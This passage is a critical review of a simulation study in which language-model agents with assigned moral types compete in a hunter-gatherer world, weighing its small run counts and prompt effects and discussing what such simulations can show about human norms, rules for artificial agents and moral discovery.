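- Universal agents help everyone and never rob or fight, even after an attack.
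- Reciprocal agents help those who treat others well in return, and may use force against the rest.
- Kin-focused agents care only about their relatives.
- Selfish agents care only about themselves. They want many children but do nothing to raise them.

The agents can gather plants, hunt, share food, talk, rob, fight and reproduce. Hunting works best in groups of about four, but whoever strikes the final blow gets all the food and decides whether to share it. Children inherit their parent's moral type unchanged. The table shows in how many runs each type still had at least one living member after 80 steps:

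| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: plentiful food, visible types, two rounds of talk per step | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| One round of talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All settings | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that universal and reciprocal morality are the most stable and that selfishness does badly everywhere. The totals support this, but in the baseline setting kin-focused agents did best and reciprocal agents survived no more often than selfish ones. Each of the other settings had four runs, so many of the differences amount to a single run.

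Universal agents survived all four runs when types were hidden. This result is more suggestive, since a type with an even chance of surviving each run would survive all four only one time in 16. The explanation is also plausible, because agents that never attack anyone are hard to mistake for enemies, whereas reciprocal agents sometimes misjudged others and lost potential partners.

An earlier version of the paper (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion about selfishness in one setting. It reported that selfish agents took over when communication was costly, because the others spent too long negotiating. That version presented example runs with an older model, GPT-4.1-mini, while the 2026 version uses GPT-5-mini. The result may have changed because of the model, or because there were too few runs to give a reliable result. The researchers later repeated the baseline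 with two other models, and kin-focused agents again did best. They did not repeat the other three settings, which provide most of the evidence for a broader morality.

The prompts gave agents many moral concepts before the first hunt. Every agent, including the selfish ones, had to record in a memory form whether the hunter who made the kill had shared the food fairly, whether that hunter was a free-rider, and how to retaliate. The instructions suggested planning retaliation after three steps without a share. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that individual agents follow their assigned dispositions, and they count only how each type fared as a finding.

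What happens to selfish agents also depends on what the models learned from human text, including how a selfish person behaves and how others should treat one. Selfish agents died out in all four runs that hid the labels, so the label alone can't explain their failure. This is only a partial check, because the other agents could still recognise selfish behaviour and respond as people in books do.

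The experiments do not show how much of the result comes from this training. Another model could identify an agent's type from its behaviour about as well after the prompts were reworded, but that shows only that the agents kept to their assigned types. A better test would put simple hand-coded agents with the same four dispositions into the same world. If the selfish ones still died out, the food supply and the need to hunt together would be enough to explain the result. If they prospered, the prompts or the training data would be the more likely cause of the original result.

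### Three uses of the results

Explaining how human norms arose takes more than showing that a norm can emerge in a simulation. Researchers would need learners without human training data, conditions based on archaeological and ethnographic evidence, and predictions they can check against records they did not use to build the model. Curry and colleagues suggest one such prediction, that societies rank moral values by which kinds of cooperation benefit them most. Lie-Panis and colleagues predict rigid rules among strangers and flexible ones among friends and family. The hunter-gatherer simulation can't explain where moral dispositions came from, because its agents had them from the start.

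A designer does not need a theory of human history to make rules for artificial agents. A rule against blocking doorways is useful if it works among the agents that will follow it. The designer needs to test it with those agents in conditions close to the ones they will face, and the tests need to include attempts to find loopholes and measurements of harm to outsiders. Training on human text does not undermine this evidence, because the agents in use will have been trained on it too. But the designer also has to justify the way rules are scored to the people they will affect. Simulations can help by showing these people what each possible way of scoring leads to.

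A simulation can show which rules succeed, but discovering that a rule is right also takes a moral premise that no simulation can supply, such as "a rule is right if it gives everyone the best prospects". Given that premise, a search could discover that a particular rule is right, possibly one that nobody expected. If independent searches with different worlds, learners and scores all produced a ban on theft, that would be strong evidence that theft damages almost any society, but it would not persuade someone who doubts that damaging a society is wrong.

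Simulations can help test the factual claims in moral arguments. People have often defended a hierarchy by predicting that society would collapse without it. If simulated societies did well without the hierarchy under a wide range of conditions, its defenders would need better evidence for that prediction.
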